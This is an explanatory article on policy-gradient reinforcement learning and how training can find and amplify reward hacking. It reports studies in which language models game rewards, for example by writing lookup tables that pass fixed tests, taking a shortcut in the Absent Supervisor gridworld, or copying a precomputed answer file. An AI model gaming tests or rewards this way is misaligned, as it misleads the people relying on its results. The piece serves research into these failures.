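# Exploration limits and exploit amplification in policy-gradient reinforcement learning

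## How policy-gradient training works and what an unintended solution is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, a person or a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of the behaviour directly. Researchers have used them to train simulated robots and video-game players. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how they later became a standard way to tune language models, first on human preferences and then on mathematics and code that a program can check.

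Policy-gradient methods learn from scores on the system's own attempts, so they cannot directly strengthen behaviour that the system never produces. If a behaviour does appear and scores well, it can quickly become common, even if nobody wanted it.

### Sixteen answers to one exercise

Suppose a language model is asked to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The prompt includes five example lists with their medians. The model writes 16 answers, and a test script runs each program on those same five lists. A program that gets all five right earns a reward of 1, and any other program earns 0. Real training runs look much like this. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) trained a reasoning model by sampling 16 answers to each question, with 32 questions per training step, and scored code by running it against test cases fixed in advance.

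The *policy* is the model seen as a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt. A *rollout* is one complete attempt drawn from that distribution, such as one program here or one episode in a video game. Rollouts differ because the model picks each token (a word or part of one) at random, according to the probabilities. The *reward* is a rollout's score, and the *advantage* is that score minus a baseline. If 4 of the 16 programs pass, the average reward is 0.25. With that average as the baseline, each passing program has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. Training then makes the 4 passing programs more likely and the 12 failing ones less likely.

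### The update and what it leaves out

In words, the update works as follows. For each sampled answer, find the direction in which the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) would have to move to make that answer more likely. Multiply this direction by the answer's advantage, and average over the answers. As a formula, for a prompt x and an answer y:

∇J(θ) = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

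Here θ is the policy's parameters, J(θ) is the expected reward, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and A is the advantage. ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and E is an average over answers drawn from the policy itself. The algorithm takes a small step in the direction of ∇J(θ), then repeats the process with new rollouts.

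The derivation is short. Expected reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of π(y | x) times the reward R(y). Only π depends on the parameters, so the gradient is the sum of R(y) · ∇π(y | x). By the chain rule ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, which means that each answer enters the sum with its own probability as a weight, and a sum with those weights is an average over samples. Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the expected gradient as it was, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. What the baseline does is reduce the noise. (The group average includes the answer's own reward, which shrinks the expected gradient to 15/16 of its size and leaves its direction alone.)

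Nobody can sum over every possible program, so training works with an estimate from the 16 that it has:

(1/16) · Σ A(x, yᵢ) · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

A program would pass even if it only looked up the answer in a table of the five example lists and their medians. Suppose the model writes such a program once in a thousand answers, and none of the 16 sampled answers is one. The gradient estimate then has no term for lookup tables, so the reward of 1 that they would have earned doesn't affect the update. The exact gradient does have a term for them, with a weight of one in a thousand. How often such a rare behaviour turns up and how quickly it then spreads depend on its starting probability and the number of rollouts.

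An answer can change in probability without receiving direct credit. A simple policy might have one adjustable score for each kind of answer and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total). Suppose a correct program has a probability of about 25 per cent, a faulty one about 75 per cent, and the lookup table 0.1 per cent. The batch with 4 passes and 12 failures raises the correct program's score and lowers the faulty program's score by the same amount. Because the faulty program had most of the probability, the total of the exponentiated scores shrinks, and the lookup table's share of it grows. With a step size of 0.1, the lookup table's probability increases by a little under 1 per cent of its value. If the policy had been right three times in four, with 12 passes and 4 failures, that probability would have fallen by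 about as much. In both cases, the change does not depend on how good the lookup table is as an answer, so an equally rare answer that consisted of a poem would gain or lose the same percentage.

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) derives the general effect of a single update on the total probability of correct tokens for a policy of this kind, and divides it into three parts. The sampled correct tokens and the sampled incorrect tokens each either raise the total or leave it unchanged. The unsampled tokens can raise or lower it. A batch with positive net reward slightly lowers their scores, while one with negative net reward slightly raises them, and this effect shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. Using the same model, *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) shows that correct answers outside the sample can lose probability even as the total probability of correct answers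 rises. In its simulation of 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct, this loss was worst at intermediate group sizes.

Both analyses give every action its own score. A neural network calculates all its probabilities from the same parameters, so an update that favours one answer also tends to favour similar answers. A language model writes token by token, and log π(y | x) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Many algorithms give every token of a passing answer the same credit. Suppose the passing programs happen to begin by copying the five examples into the file as a self-check. Training makes that opening more likely, and a lookup table begins with the same lines. Training can therefore make a behaviour more likely before the policy has ever produced it. The effect may also extend well beyond the original task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang,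 Tian and colleagues (2026), reviews evidence that models which learn harmless-looking shortcuts can go on to broader misbehaviour such as deception.

### PPO, GRPO and the source of the data

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how far the policy moves on one batch of rollouts. Rollouts are expensive, and it is tempting to take several gradient steps on the same ones, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that this often leads to "destructively large policy updates". PPO tracks the ratio r between an action's new probability and its probability when the batch was fresh, and maximises the average of

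min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where the clip function holds r between its two limits and ε is a small number, say 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 10 per cent, the push on it stops once the probability passes 12 per cent. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with no limit at all. The next batch starts from the new policy, so the clip slows the growth of a behaviour from batch to batch and sets no ceiling on it. PPO also trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come, and uses the prediction as the baseline. Lambert points out a drawback of the clip for rare steps: a token whose ratio leaves the permitted range gets no gradient, which can keep a model from learning an important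 step that it seldom takes. CISPO, a newer variant, caps the weight of such a token and keeps its gradient.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function. GRPO uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt as its baseline, as in the median exercise. It subtracts this baseline from each reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With 4 passes out of 16, the advantages are about +1.73 for a pass and −0.58 for a failure. With a single pass, the successful answer gets +3.87, so a lone success is reinforced much more strongly than one of several, whether it calculated the median or looked it up. When all 16 rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. GRPO keeps PPO's clip and adds a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model,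 although according to Lambert many recent training runs for reasoning omit that penalty.

On-policy data are rollouts from the current policy, so they contain only what the policy already does. Off-policy data come from elsewhere, such as an older version of the model, another model or a person, and may contain behaviour that the current policy would almost never produce. PPO and GRPO are derived as on-policy methods but are slightly off-policy in practice. In *DeepSeek-R1*, each round of generation produced 8,192 answers, which were used for 16 consecutive updates, so the later updates used answers from a model that had already changed. Larger gaps measurably worsen results. *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning on correct answers from the initial model with fine-tuning on correct answers from the current model. The two did about equally well early in training, when the models were still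 nearly the same, but using the current model's answers worked clearly better later.

### Exploits, reward hacking and edge instantiation

The lookup table is an *exploit*, a behaviour that earns high reward without doing what the designers intended. Earning reward through exploits is called *reward hacking*. Wang and colleagues describe the problem as a gap between the proxy reward that training measures and the true objective that the developers have in mind. Here the proxy is a correct result on five known lists, and the true objective is a correct result on any list.

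Under a stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues, reward hacking begins only where optimising the proxy lowers expected performance on the true objective. A policy that replaces working programs with lookup tables meets this definition, but one that replaces only failing programs does not, because its test scores rise while its true performance stays the same. The broader definition covers both cases and is more useful for following a policy through training, since the update gives the lookup table the same credit in each.

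Exploits can arise even without a careless test script. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) were surprised when seekers in a simulated game of hide-and-seek used the physics of the simulation to climb onto boxes and ride them to the hiders' shelter. DeepSeek scored reasoning tasks with fixed rules because it had observed reward hacking when a neural network did the scoring, but a policy can exploit fixed rules too, as the lookup table does.

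Edge instantiation, which the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes in a 2016 wiki article of the same name, is the proposal that for most goals one might write down, the highest-scoring outcome is an extreme that looks weird to the person who wrote the goal. For example, a household that wants the smallest possible January heating bill can turn the thermostat down a degree, but switching the boiler off and letting the pipes freeze gives the smallest bill, and the goal doesn't rule this out because it doesn't mention indoor temperature. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values.

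Yudkowsky argues that a pass-or-fail reward does not remove the problem. No program can score more than 1, but a maximiser can still raise its probability of success, say from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, and may take extreme measures to do it. The same applies to the median exercise, where a policy that tries to calculate the median passes a quarter of the time and one that always writes the lookup table passes every time. Always writing the lookup table therefore earns the maximum expected reward, which a policy that calculates the median could match only if it never made a mistake. It is disputed whether a process that learns from samples ever reaches that maximum.

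Whether training reaches an exploit is therefore a separate question from whether it stays there. The lookup table's reward can affect the policy only once a lookup table is sampled in a batch, either by luck or because earlier updates have made it more likely. Once all 16 answers in a group are lookup tables, every answer scores 1 and every advantage is zero, so that group does not push the policy back towards programs that calculate a median.

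## The argument that training misses solutions it never samples

Yudkowsky's argument about edge instantiation concerns an agent that compares possible plans and carries out the best one, so it doesn't address sampling. How far it applies to policy-gradient training depends on how widely that training searches.

### Yudkowsky's argument from a wide search

One of Yudkowsky's examples comes from an exchange with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had suggested giving AI systems the goal of making people smile and teaching it with pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system would fill all the space it could reach with microscopic smiley faces. Because the goal depends on the number of faces, and smaller faces leave room for more, the system would make each face as small as it could while still having it count. Yudkowsky does not attribute such results to vague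 wording alone.

In steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A goal that people write down or teach usually omits something they care about.
2. Maximising a goal does not repair the omission, since most possible goals give no weight to what their author meant.
3. The highest-scoring option tends to push whatever the goal omits to an extreme.
4. A capable agent searches more options than its designers can picture.
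5. The search arrives at the highest-scoring option, or close to it.

Yudkowsky lists the first two as assumptions, calling them "complexity of values" and the "orthogonality thesis". The last is true by definition for an ideal maximiser, but for a policy that learns from samples it is a claim about what training does, and it could be false.

Yudkowsky also doubts that designers can patch a goal one loophole at a time. In his example, an agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace, so its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent stays within the limit by building helper machines that flood the workplace instead. This too depends on how broadly the agent searches, because the patch would work if the agent never considered helpers.

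### Turner's objection

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) disputes that reinforcement learning carries out such a search. Suppose a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button each time it succeeds. Each press strengthens what led to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button triggers training. Turner argues that this knowledge alone gives the robot no motive to seize the button. The robot has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so training has never strengthened that motive.

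Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning ends at the best possible policy, but Turner argues that their conditions fail in the real world. One method they cover, value iteration, keeps a table of every state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to its neighbours, so a large reward anywhere eventually influences decisions everywhere. But a real agent has to find rewards by acting, and one that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

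Turner also considers the argument that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce agents that pursue reward. He answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, an agent that heads for red objects gets as much reward as one that pursues reward itself.

Turner has since narrowed the essay's argument. The original version claimed that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022 Turner withdrew this as a general rule and claimed only that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. A note from September 2023 limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world, such as PPO. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted online in 2024, the pseudonymous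 writer Gwern holds that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms. The algorithm matters because a system that plans can act on a reward that it predicts but has never received.

The objection concerns both motives and exploration. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. A policy that writes lookup tables need not fit this definition, since it may only have learned a habit that passes tests. Widespread cheating on tests therefore does not refute Turner's claim about motives. But usage varies. In a review beneath the essay, Olli Järviniemi counts one model's hacking of unit tests as reward-seeking, though he agrees with Turner that nobody can assume such behaviour by definition.

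The point about exploration matters more for exploits in general, but it applies only to direct strengthening. Turner allows that learning can also spread to similar cases. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to run from large furry animals in general.

### Replies to the objection

Yudkowsky's article, which predates Turner's essay, already contains the reply that exploration improves with capability. An agent that can make people smile only by pleasing them will appear to work as intended, but extreme options become available once it can search more widely. In coding, a better programmer knows more ways to pass a test, so a strong model may readily sample a trick that a weak model would almost never try.

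Turner's essay includes the counter-argument that a sufficiently capable robot that cares about tidying would leave its own button alone, because it would foresee that pressing it would make it care about something else instead. But this protection requires stable goals and an understanding of the training process. It gives no reason to expect a model to avoid a shortcut that looks like a normal way of finishing the job.

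An agent could also find an exploit by luck. Turner himself asks what happens if the agent hits the button early in training, while exploring. He accepts that training would then make another press more likely, and advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can model the consequences. Developers can do this with a physical button but not with a flawed test script, because every rollout has to go through the script to get a score. Under GRPO, a rollout that is the only success in its group also receives an especially large advantage.

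Another reply is that a language model learns about programming tricks, games and cheating during pretraining, so its first rollouts in reinforcement learning may already contain exploits. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that pretraining changes the starting point in a way he had not yet analysed. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) support this reply by attributing exploits to the competence that a model brings to a task, which leads it directly to the nearest reward.

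### Evidence that would decide between them

Experiments can settle only some of these claims. The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals are possible, so no training run can confirm or refute it. One working exploit is enough to prove that a particular reward omits something. Experiments can test the rest, at least for a given model and task.

| Claim | Observation in favour | Observation against |
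|---|---|---|
| The highest-scoring behaviour is an unwanted one | A full search of a small environment puts an exploit on top | The intended behaviour scores at least as well |
| Training reaches the highest-scoring behaviour | Runs with different random seeds all end there | Runs settle on something that scores less |
| Reward does not strengthen behaviour that the policy never samples | An exploit stays absent as long as no rollout contains it | Training on other behaviour alone makes the exploit common |
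| More capable models sample more exploits | The rate before training on the task rises with ability | The rate stays level or falls |
| Pretraining on text supplies exploits | A model with no reinforcement learning produces them | Exploits appear only after reinforcement learning |

### Exploits before any training on the task

The AI Safety Gridworlds, which Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017, are small grid games for studying unsafe behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao turned them into text, so that a language model reads a grid of characters and answers with a move. Several of the games have both an observed reward, which training would use, and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted. The prompt identifies the agent's symbol and its available moves, but not the goal or the reward.

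Çağatan and Zhao tested four models without training them on the games. In Tomato Watering, the agent is supposed to water plants but can also use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the observed reward and 3.4 on the hidden one, which is consistent with it using the bucket. In Boat Race, the agent is rewarded for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction but is supposed to complete laps. GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off a single tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and had a hidden score of 48.4.

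In a third game, Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a tile where the agent loses points only if a supervisor is present. All four models had higher observed rewards than hidden rewards, with GPT-5-mini averaging 28.1 observed and 13.4 hidden. But the models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there, which suggests that they ignored the supervisor. This is a weaker finding than if they had taken advantage of the supervisor's absence.

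A model that isn't told the goal can also fail because it misunderstands what the goal is. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, so a good part of the failure came from the missing instruction. It still scored lower than the Thinking model, which wasn't given that instruction.

These results show that exploits can appear before training on a task, but they don't show that pretraining on text alone produced them. Çağatan and Zhao note that training for such models typically includes reinforcement learning on code and mathematics. They tested four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and found no comparable gap between the two scores before reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence against the role of pretraining, because the small models played so badly that they could hardly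 have exploited anything.

### What training did in the gridworlds

The researchers then trained the small models with GRPO on four of the games. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. Both were far above its starting score of −62.5, so training improved the intended behaviour but also opened a gap between the two rewards. In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models settled into the loop on one tile, with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0.

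Çağatan and Zhao describe these outcomes as exploration failures, in which the model locks into a rewarded behavior before it finds the safe policy. They tried to prevent this by prompting the model to explore, giving it a longer record of past moves, assigning finer-grained credit to individual steps, and adding a bonus for randomness. The exploration prompt delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor, but none of the measures stopped it.

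Their own numbers suggest another explanation for both games. An observed reward of 40 is roughly the maximum in Absent Supervisor, so wider exploration could hardly have found a solution that scored much higher. In Boat Race, the laps of Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an observed reward of about 24, barely more than the loop's 22. Even if the small models had sampled full laps, training would have favored the laps only weakly. The loop is also an easy habit close to where the model starts, not an extreme solution of the kind Yudkowsky describes.

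Island Navigation is a clearer case of a missed solution. The agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water, and the observed reward matches what the designers wanted. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode early and avoids the penalty for each further step. They did not learn to reach the goal, although it was worth far more. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach it and scored about 45, but other runs of the same model did not. Training can therefore miss the highest-scoring behaviour even in a small environment.

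The four larger models, by contrast, scored between 43.7 and 46.0 on this game without training on it. This supports the reply that more capable models explore more widely. It also shows that the sampling limit applies to good solutions as much as to bad ones. A weak model may therefore miss the intended answer and settle on an exploit because it is easier to find.

### Models with and without reinforcement learning

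In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on longer tasks with files and a command line. Every task had an honest solution but also allowed shortcuts. One task was to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which took about eight steps to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 instead found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions did not mention, and copied the answers in two steps. Thaman identified such cases by applying fixed rules to records of commands and file access. The rules agreed with a manual check in 94 per cent of the flagged runs examined.

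The comparison that comes closest to testing the effect of reinforcement learning is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly by imitating example answers, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6 per cent of runs (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent (10.0 to 18.5). The gap was similar in all four families of tasks.

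Thaman calls this an observational comparison, since the two models differ in all their training after the shared stage. R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning than V3, but it also lacked V3's training in imitating good answers. The same pattern appeared at other companies. GPT-4o had an exploit rate of 0.9 per cent, while o3, which relies much more on reinforcement learning, had a rate of 11.8 per cent. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training also included reinforcement learning, used no exploits on the standard tasks and had rates of 1.8 and 1.2 per cent on harder versions. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't produce a high rate by itself, and the rest of the training matters too.

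In 72 per cent of the exploits by models that expose their reasoning, that reasoning included an explicit justification, typically that the shortcut was quicker or more practical. This fits Turner's view that a policy can earn reward without pursuing it, although written reasoning does not always reliably show why a model made a choice.

V3's rate of 0.6 per cent is about one run in 170, which is rare, but a training process that samples thousands of answers is likely to sample it. It is not R1-Zero's starting rate, however, because R1-Zero never went through V3's later training. Thaman did not test the pretrained model that they share, so the comparison does not show whether reinforcement learning made existing exploits more common or whether the exploits first appeared during it.

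## The mathematics of finding and spreading a rare behaviour

DeepSeek-V3's exploit appeared in 0.6 per cent of runs. For an exploit this rare to take over a policy, training has to sample it and then make it more likely. A short calculation for a simplified policy shows how fast both stages are and why an exploit can be hard to remove once it has taken over.

### Waiting for the first sample

Suppose each rollout shows a certain behaviour with probability p, independently of the others. One rollout misses it with probability 1 − p, and N rollouts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that a batch of N contains it at least once is therefore

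1 − (1 − p)^N

When N·p is far below 1, this is almost exactly N·p, and the first hit takes about 1/(N·p) batches on average.

With 256 rollouts per training step, a behaviour as common as V3's exploits would appear in 79 per cent of steps. A behaviour with probability p = 10⁻³ per rollout would appear in about 23 per cent of steps, or once every four to five steps on average. At p = 10⁻⁶ the average wait is about 3,900 steps, and at p = 10⁻⁹ it is 3.9 million, which is longer than any ordinary training run. At p = 10⁻⁶, the behaviour would appear within 2,700 steps in half of all runs, but in one run in twenty it would take more than 11,700.

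None of these probabilities is zero, because the exponentials in the softmax function are always positive. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) states that a softmax policy with finite starting scores has "full support" over all actions. A language model therefore gives some probability to every possible text, but that probability is a product over tokens and shrinks quickly. A trick that needs three separate choices, each of which the model makes once in a thousand times, has a probability of one in a billion. Time therefore limits what training can find. The exception is that many programs that generate text discard the least likely tokens before drawing one, which sets some probabilities to zero. In the equations that *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives for GRPO, a behaviour whose probability starts at exactly zero stays there however long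 training lasts.

The formula treats all rollouts as interchangeable, but a batch usually consists of groups of answers to the same prompt. Suppose a policy uses an exploit on only one prompt in a thousand, but uses it there every time. The exploit's overall rate is still one in a thousand, but a batch of 16 prompts with 16 answers each has a 1.6 per cent chance of containing it, instead of the 23 per cent the formula gives. Even when the exploit did appear, it would have no effect on training under GRPO, since all 16 answers to that prompt earn the same reward.

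The formula also assumes that p is constant, although training on other behaviour can change it. If p starts at 10⁻⁶ and this raises it by 1 per cent a step, the behaviour appears in half of all runs within about 335 steps instead of 2,700. A small, steady rise in p can therefore matter more than a larger batch.

Very low rates are also hard to measure. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) used data on 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. The model never solved 4.0 per cent of them, and they count these among the problems on which no amount of extra sampling would help. That is true only if the chance of success is zero. A solution with a 1 per cent probability on each attempt has a 53 per cent chance of not appearing in 64 attempts.

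### From a rare behaviour to half of all rollouts

Suppose a policy has only two behaviours, an exploit with probability p and an honest attempt with probability 1 − p. A single parameter θ sets p through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is the softmax for two options. If the exploit earns D more reward than the honest attempt on average, the expected reward is a constant plus D·p.

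The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p). A small increase in θ therefore raises the expected reward at the rate D·p(1 − p), and the plain policy gradient moves θ at that rate. To find the effect on p, multiply by the slope once more:

dp/dt = D · p²(1 − p)²

Time t is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. The probability p is squared because a behaviour with half the probability turns up half as often, and each time it does, the update adds about half as much to its probability.

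The natural gradient is a variant that corrects for the flatness of the sigmoid near 0 and 1. It divides the gradient by p(1 − p), which is the Fisher information of this policy, a measure of how strongly the probabilities respond to θ. That leaves θ rising at the constant rate D, so

dp/dt = D · p(1 − p)

This is the logistic curve, which also describes the spread of a favourable gene through a population. Under the natural gradient, the time for the behaviour's probability to rise from p to one half is ln((1 − p)/p)/D. Under the plain gradient, it is roughly 1/(D·p). The exact solutions for D = 1 are as follows.

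| Starting probability | Time to one half, plain gradient | Time to one half, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 13 | 2.2 |
| 1 per cent | 108 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,013 | 6.9 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 million | 13.8 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 billion | 20.7 |

When the exploit is a thousand times rarer, the plain gradient takes about a thousand times as long, but the natural gradient takes only 6.9 units of time longer. Researchers have measured such delays in language models by rewarding a rare keyword.

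Under the plain gradient, an exploit's growth also looks sudden. An exploit needs 1,013 units of time to grow from 0.1 per cent to one half. It takes 905 units to reach 1 per cent, another 95 to reach 10 per cent, and only 13 more to reach one half. Someone who checks a few dozen rollouts now and then would see no sign of it for most of the run.

Rad and colleagues derive the same p²(1 − p)² factor for GRPO, with the difference in average advantage in place of D. The sign of this difference should determine which behaviour takes over, and its size should affect only the speed. To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python exercises with a grader that made errors at rates they chose. Accuracy rose when the grader accepted correct programs more often than incorrect ones, and fell when it did the opposite. The experiment used random grading errors rather than exploits,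 but the equation is the same for both. If honest attempts at the median exercise pass a quarter of the time and lookup tables always pass, D is 0.75 in favour of the lookup table.

Practical algorithms follow neither curve exactly. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, note that researchers often interpret PPO as a form of natural gradient, which would place it nearer the fast curve. However, if a single token decides between the exploit and an honest attempt, and PPO's clip limits the growth of the exploit's probability to a factor of 1.2 per batch, that probability needs at least 35 batches to rise from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent.

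### What GRPO does with a lone success

Suppose 15 of 16 answers earn some reward a and the remaining one earns a + D. The average is a + D/16, so the best answer lies 15D/16 above it. The population standard deviation of the 16 rewards is D·√15/16. Dividing one by the other gives √15, the same 3.87 as in the median exercise, and D cancels. For a group of size G the lone success gets

A = √(G − 1)

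Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, an answer that scores 1.00 where the others score 0.99 has the same advantage as one that scores 1 where the others score 0. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general formula for pass-or-fail rewards: in a group of G answers with k successes, each success has an advantage of √((G − k)/k). Some versions of GRPO use the sample standard deviation. For those, *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) derives an advantage of (G − 1)/√G for a single success, which is 3.75 in a group of 16. In groups of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026).

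The cancellation weakens when D is about as small as the tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator. It also requires the other answers to score alike. If four genuine solutions pass alongside one lookup table, all five get an advantage of √(11/5), or about 1.48.

To find the average growth, combine the size of an update with how often it happens. Bay and Yearick prove that a group with k successes moves a one-parameter policy by √(k(G − k))/G. When p is small, nearly every group with any success has exactly one, and such groups occur with probability close to G·p. The average change in θ is therefore about p·√(G − 1), and multiplying by the slope p gives

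dp/dt ≈ √(G − 1) · p²

For groups of 16, this is nearly 4 times the plain gradient's rate when D = 1 and nearly 40 times when D = 0.1. The rate still depends on the square of the behaviour's probability, as it does for the plain gradient.

With a learning rate of 1, a lone success in a group of 16 multiplies the exploit's odds by 1.27. If the exploit starts with a probability of 0.1 per cent, the first hit takes 63 groups on average, the second about 49 more, and the third about 39 more. Over the whole growth curve, the exploit takes about 270 units of time to reach a probability of one half, compared with 1,013 under the plain gradient.

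Larger groups would speed up the exploit's growth further. With unlimited answers per prompt, a success with a probability of 0.1 per cent would have an advantage of √(0.999/0.001), or about 32, so the 3.87 from a group of 16 is far too low. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the group estimate is too low for successes on any prompt where they are rarer than failures. Rad and colleagues find that growth is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2) in the limit of large groups, which would take the exploit from 0.1 to 50 per cent in 63 units.

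Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each with one parameter, with and without dividing by the standard deviation. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the average success rate on the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start was 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. The division helps a model learn from rare correct answers, and because it depends only on rewards, it would help the model learn a rare exploit just as much.

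### Why a dominant exploit stays

When 99 per cent of rollouts use the exploit, 85 per cent of groups of 16 contain only exploits, and those groups give no signal. In a group with one honest attempt, all 16 rewards are equal if that attempt passes, so it gains nothing. If it fails, it gets an advantage of −3.87 and each exploit gets +0.26, so the update makes honest attempts rarer still. Honest attempts could become more common only by earning more than the exploit, which is impossible because the exploit already earns the maximum pass-or-fail reward of 1.

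Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the complete record of prompts, answers and rewards has the same distribution whether the accepted answers are correct or not. To detect exploits, a monitor therefore needs information about correctness beyond the grader's verdicts, such as an audit of a few accepted answers.

Under the plain gradient, when two behaviours have equal rewards, the more common one gains share relative to the other for as long as something worse remains. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) proves this for a softmax policy with a separate score for each behaviour. Each score changes at a rate equal to the behaviour's probability times its advantage, so when two behaviours have the same advantage, the more probable one gains faster.

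For example, suppose lookup tables have a probability of 10 per cent, correct programs 5 per cent and failing programs 85 per cent. By the time failing programs have fallen to 1 per cent, lookup tables are at 94 per cent and correct programs at about 4.5 per cent. The ratio of lookup tables to correct programs has grown from 2:1 to 21:1, although both earn a reward of 1. Under the natural gradient, the ratio would have stayed at 2:1.

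### Committing too early

A policy can also settle on a behaviour that earns less than another. Suppose action A pays 1 and action B pays 2. The policy starts with 50 per cent on each, and the algorithm takes one sample per update and follows the natural gradient with a learning rate of 1 and no baseline. Both rewards are positive, so every update raises the probability of whichever action the algorithm has just sampled. If the first sample is A, its probability jumps to 88 per cent. A second A brings it to 96 per cent and a third to 98.5. The chance of sampling A forever is

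0.5 × 0.88 × 0.96 × 0.985 × … ≈ 0.41

In about four runs out of ten, the policy never tries B at all.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues simulated an equivalent problem in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. They ran it 100 times at each of three learning rates. The share of runs that settled on the worse action rose with the learning rate, from 5 to 14 to 22 per cent.

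Mei and colleagues generalised this result with a quantity they call the *committal rate*. An action's committal rate measures how fast the probability of doing anything else shrinks if the algorithm samples that action at every step. If that probability shrinks like 1/t^α after t steps, the committal rate is α. They proved that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action.

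The threshold comes from the infinite product above. If the probability of trying something else falls as 1/t, the probabilities sum to infinity, and the algorithm will eventually try something else. If it falls as 1/t², the sum is finite, and the algorithm may never try anything else. The plain softmax gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. The natural gradient has an infinite rate because the probability of trying something else shrinks exponentially.

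A low committal rate is necessary but not sufficient, because an algorithm that never changes the policy has a rate of zero and learns nothing. Mei and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, an algorithm that learns only from its own samples can be certain of reaching the best action or converge faster than 1/t, but not both. They suggest that this trade-off explains why practical algorithms depend so much on the random seed and why it helps to do several runs and keep the best. Their proofs assume positive, noise-free rewards.

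The choice of baseline can also affect which action a run settles on. In another of Chung and colleagues' examples, with three actions that give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline that minimised the noise let some runs settle on the action worth 0.7. With the average reward as the baseline, all 15 runs ended at the best action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later showed that a baseline of this kind can guarantee that the natural gradient converges to the best action.

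GRPO also subtracts the average reward of each group of samples, so it reinforces a behaviour only when that behaviour's reward is above the group average, however often it is sampled.

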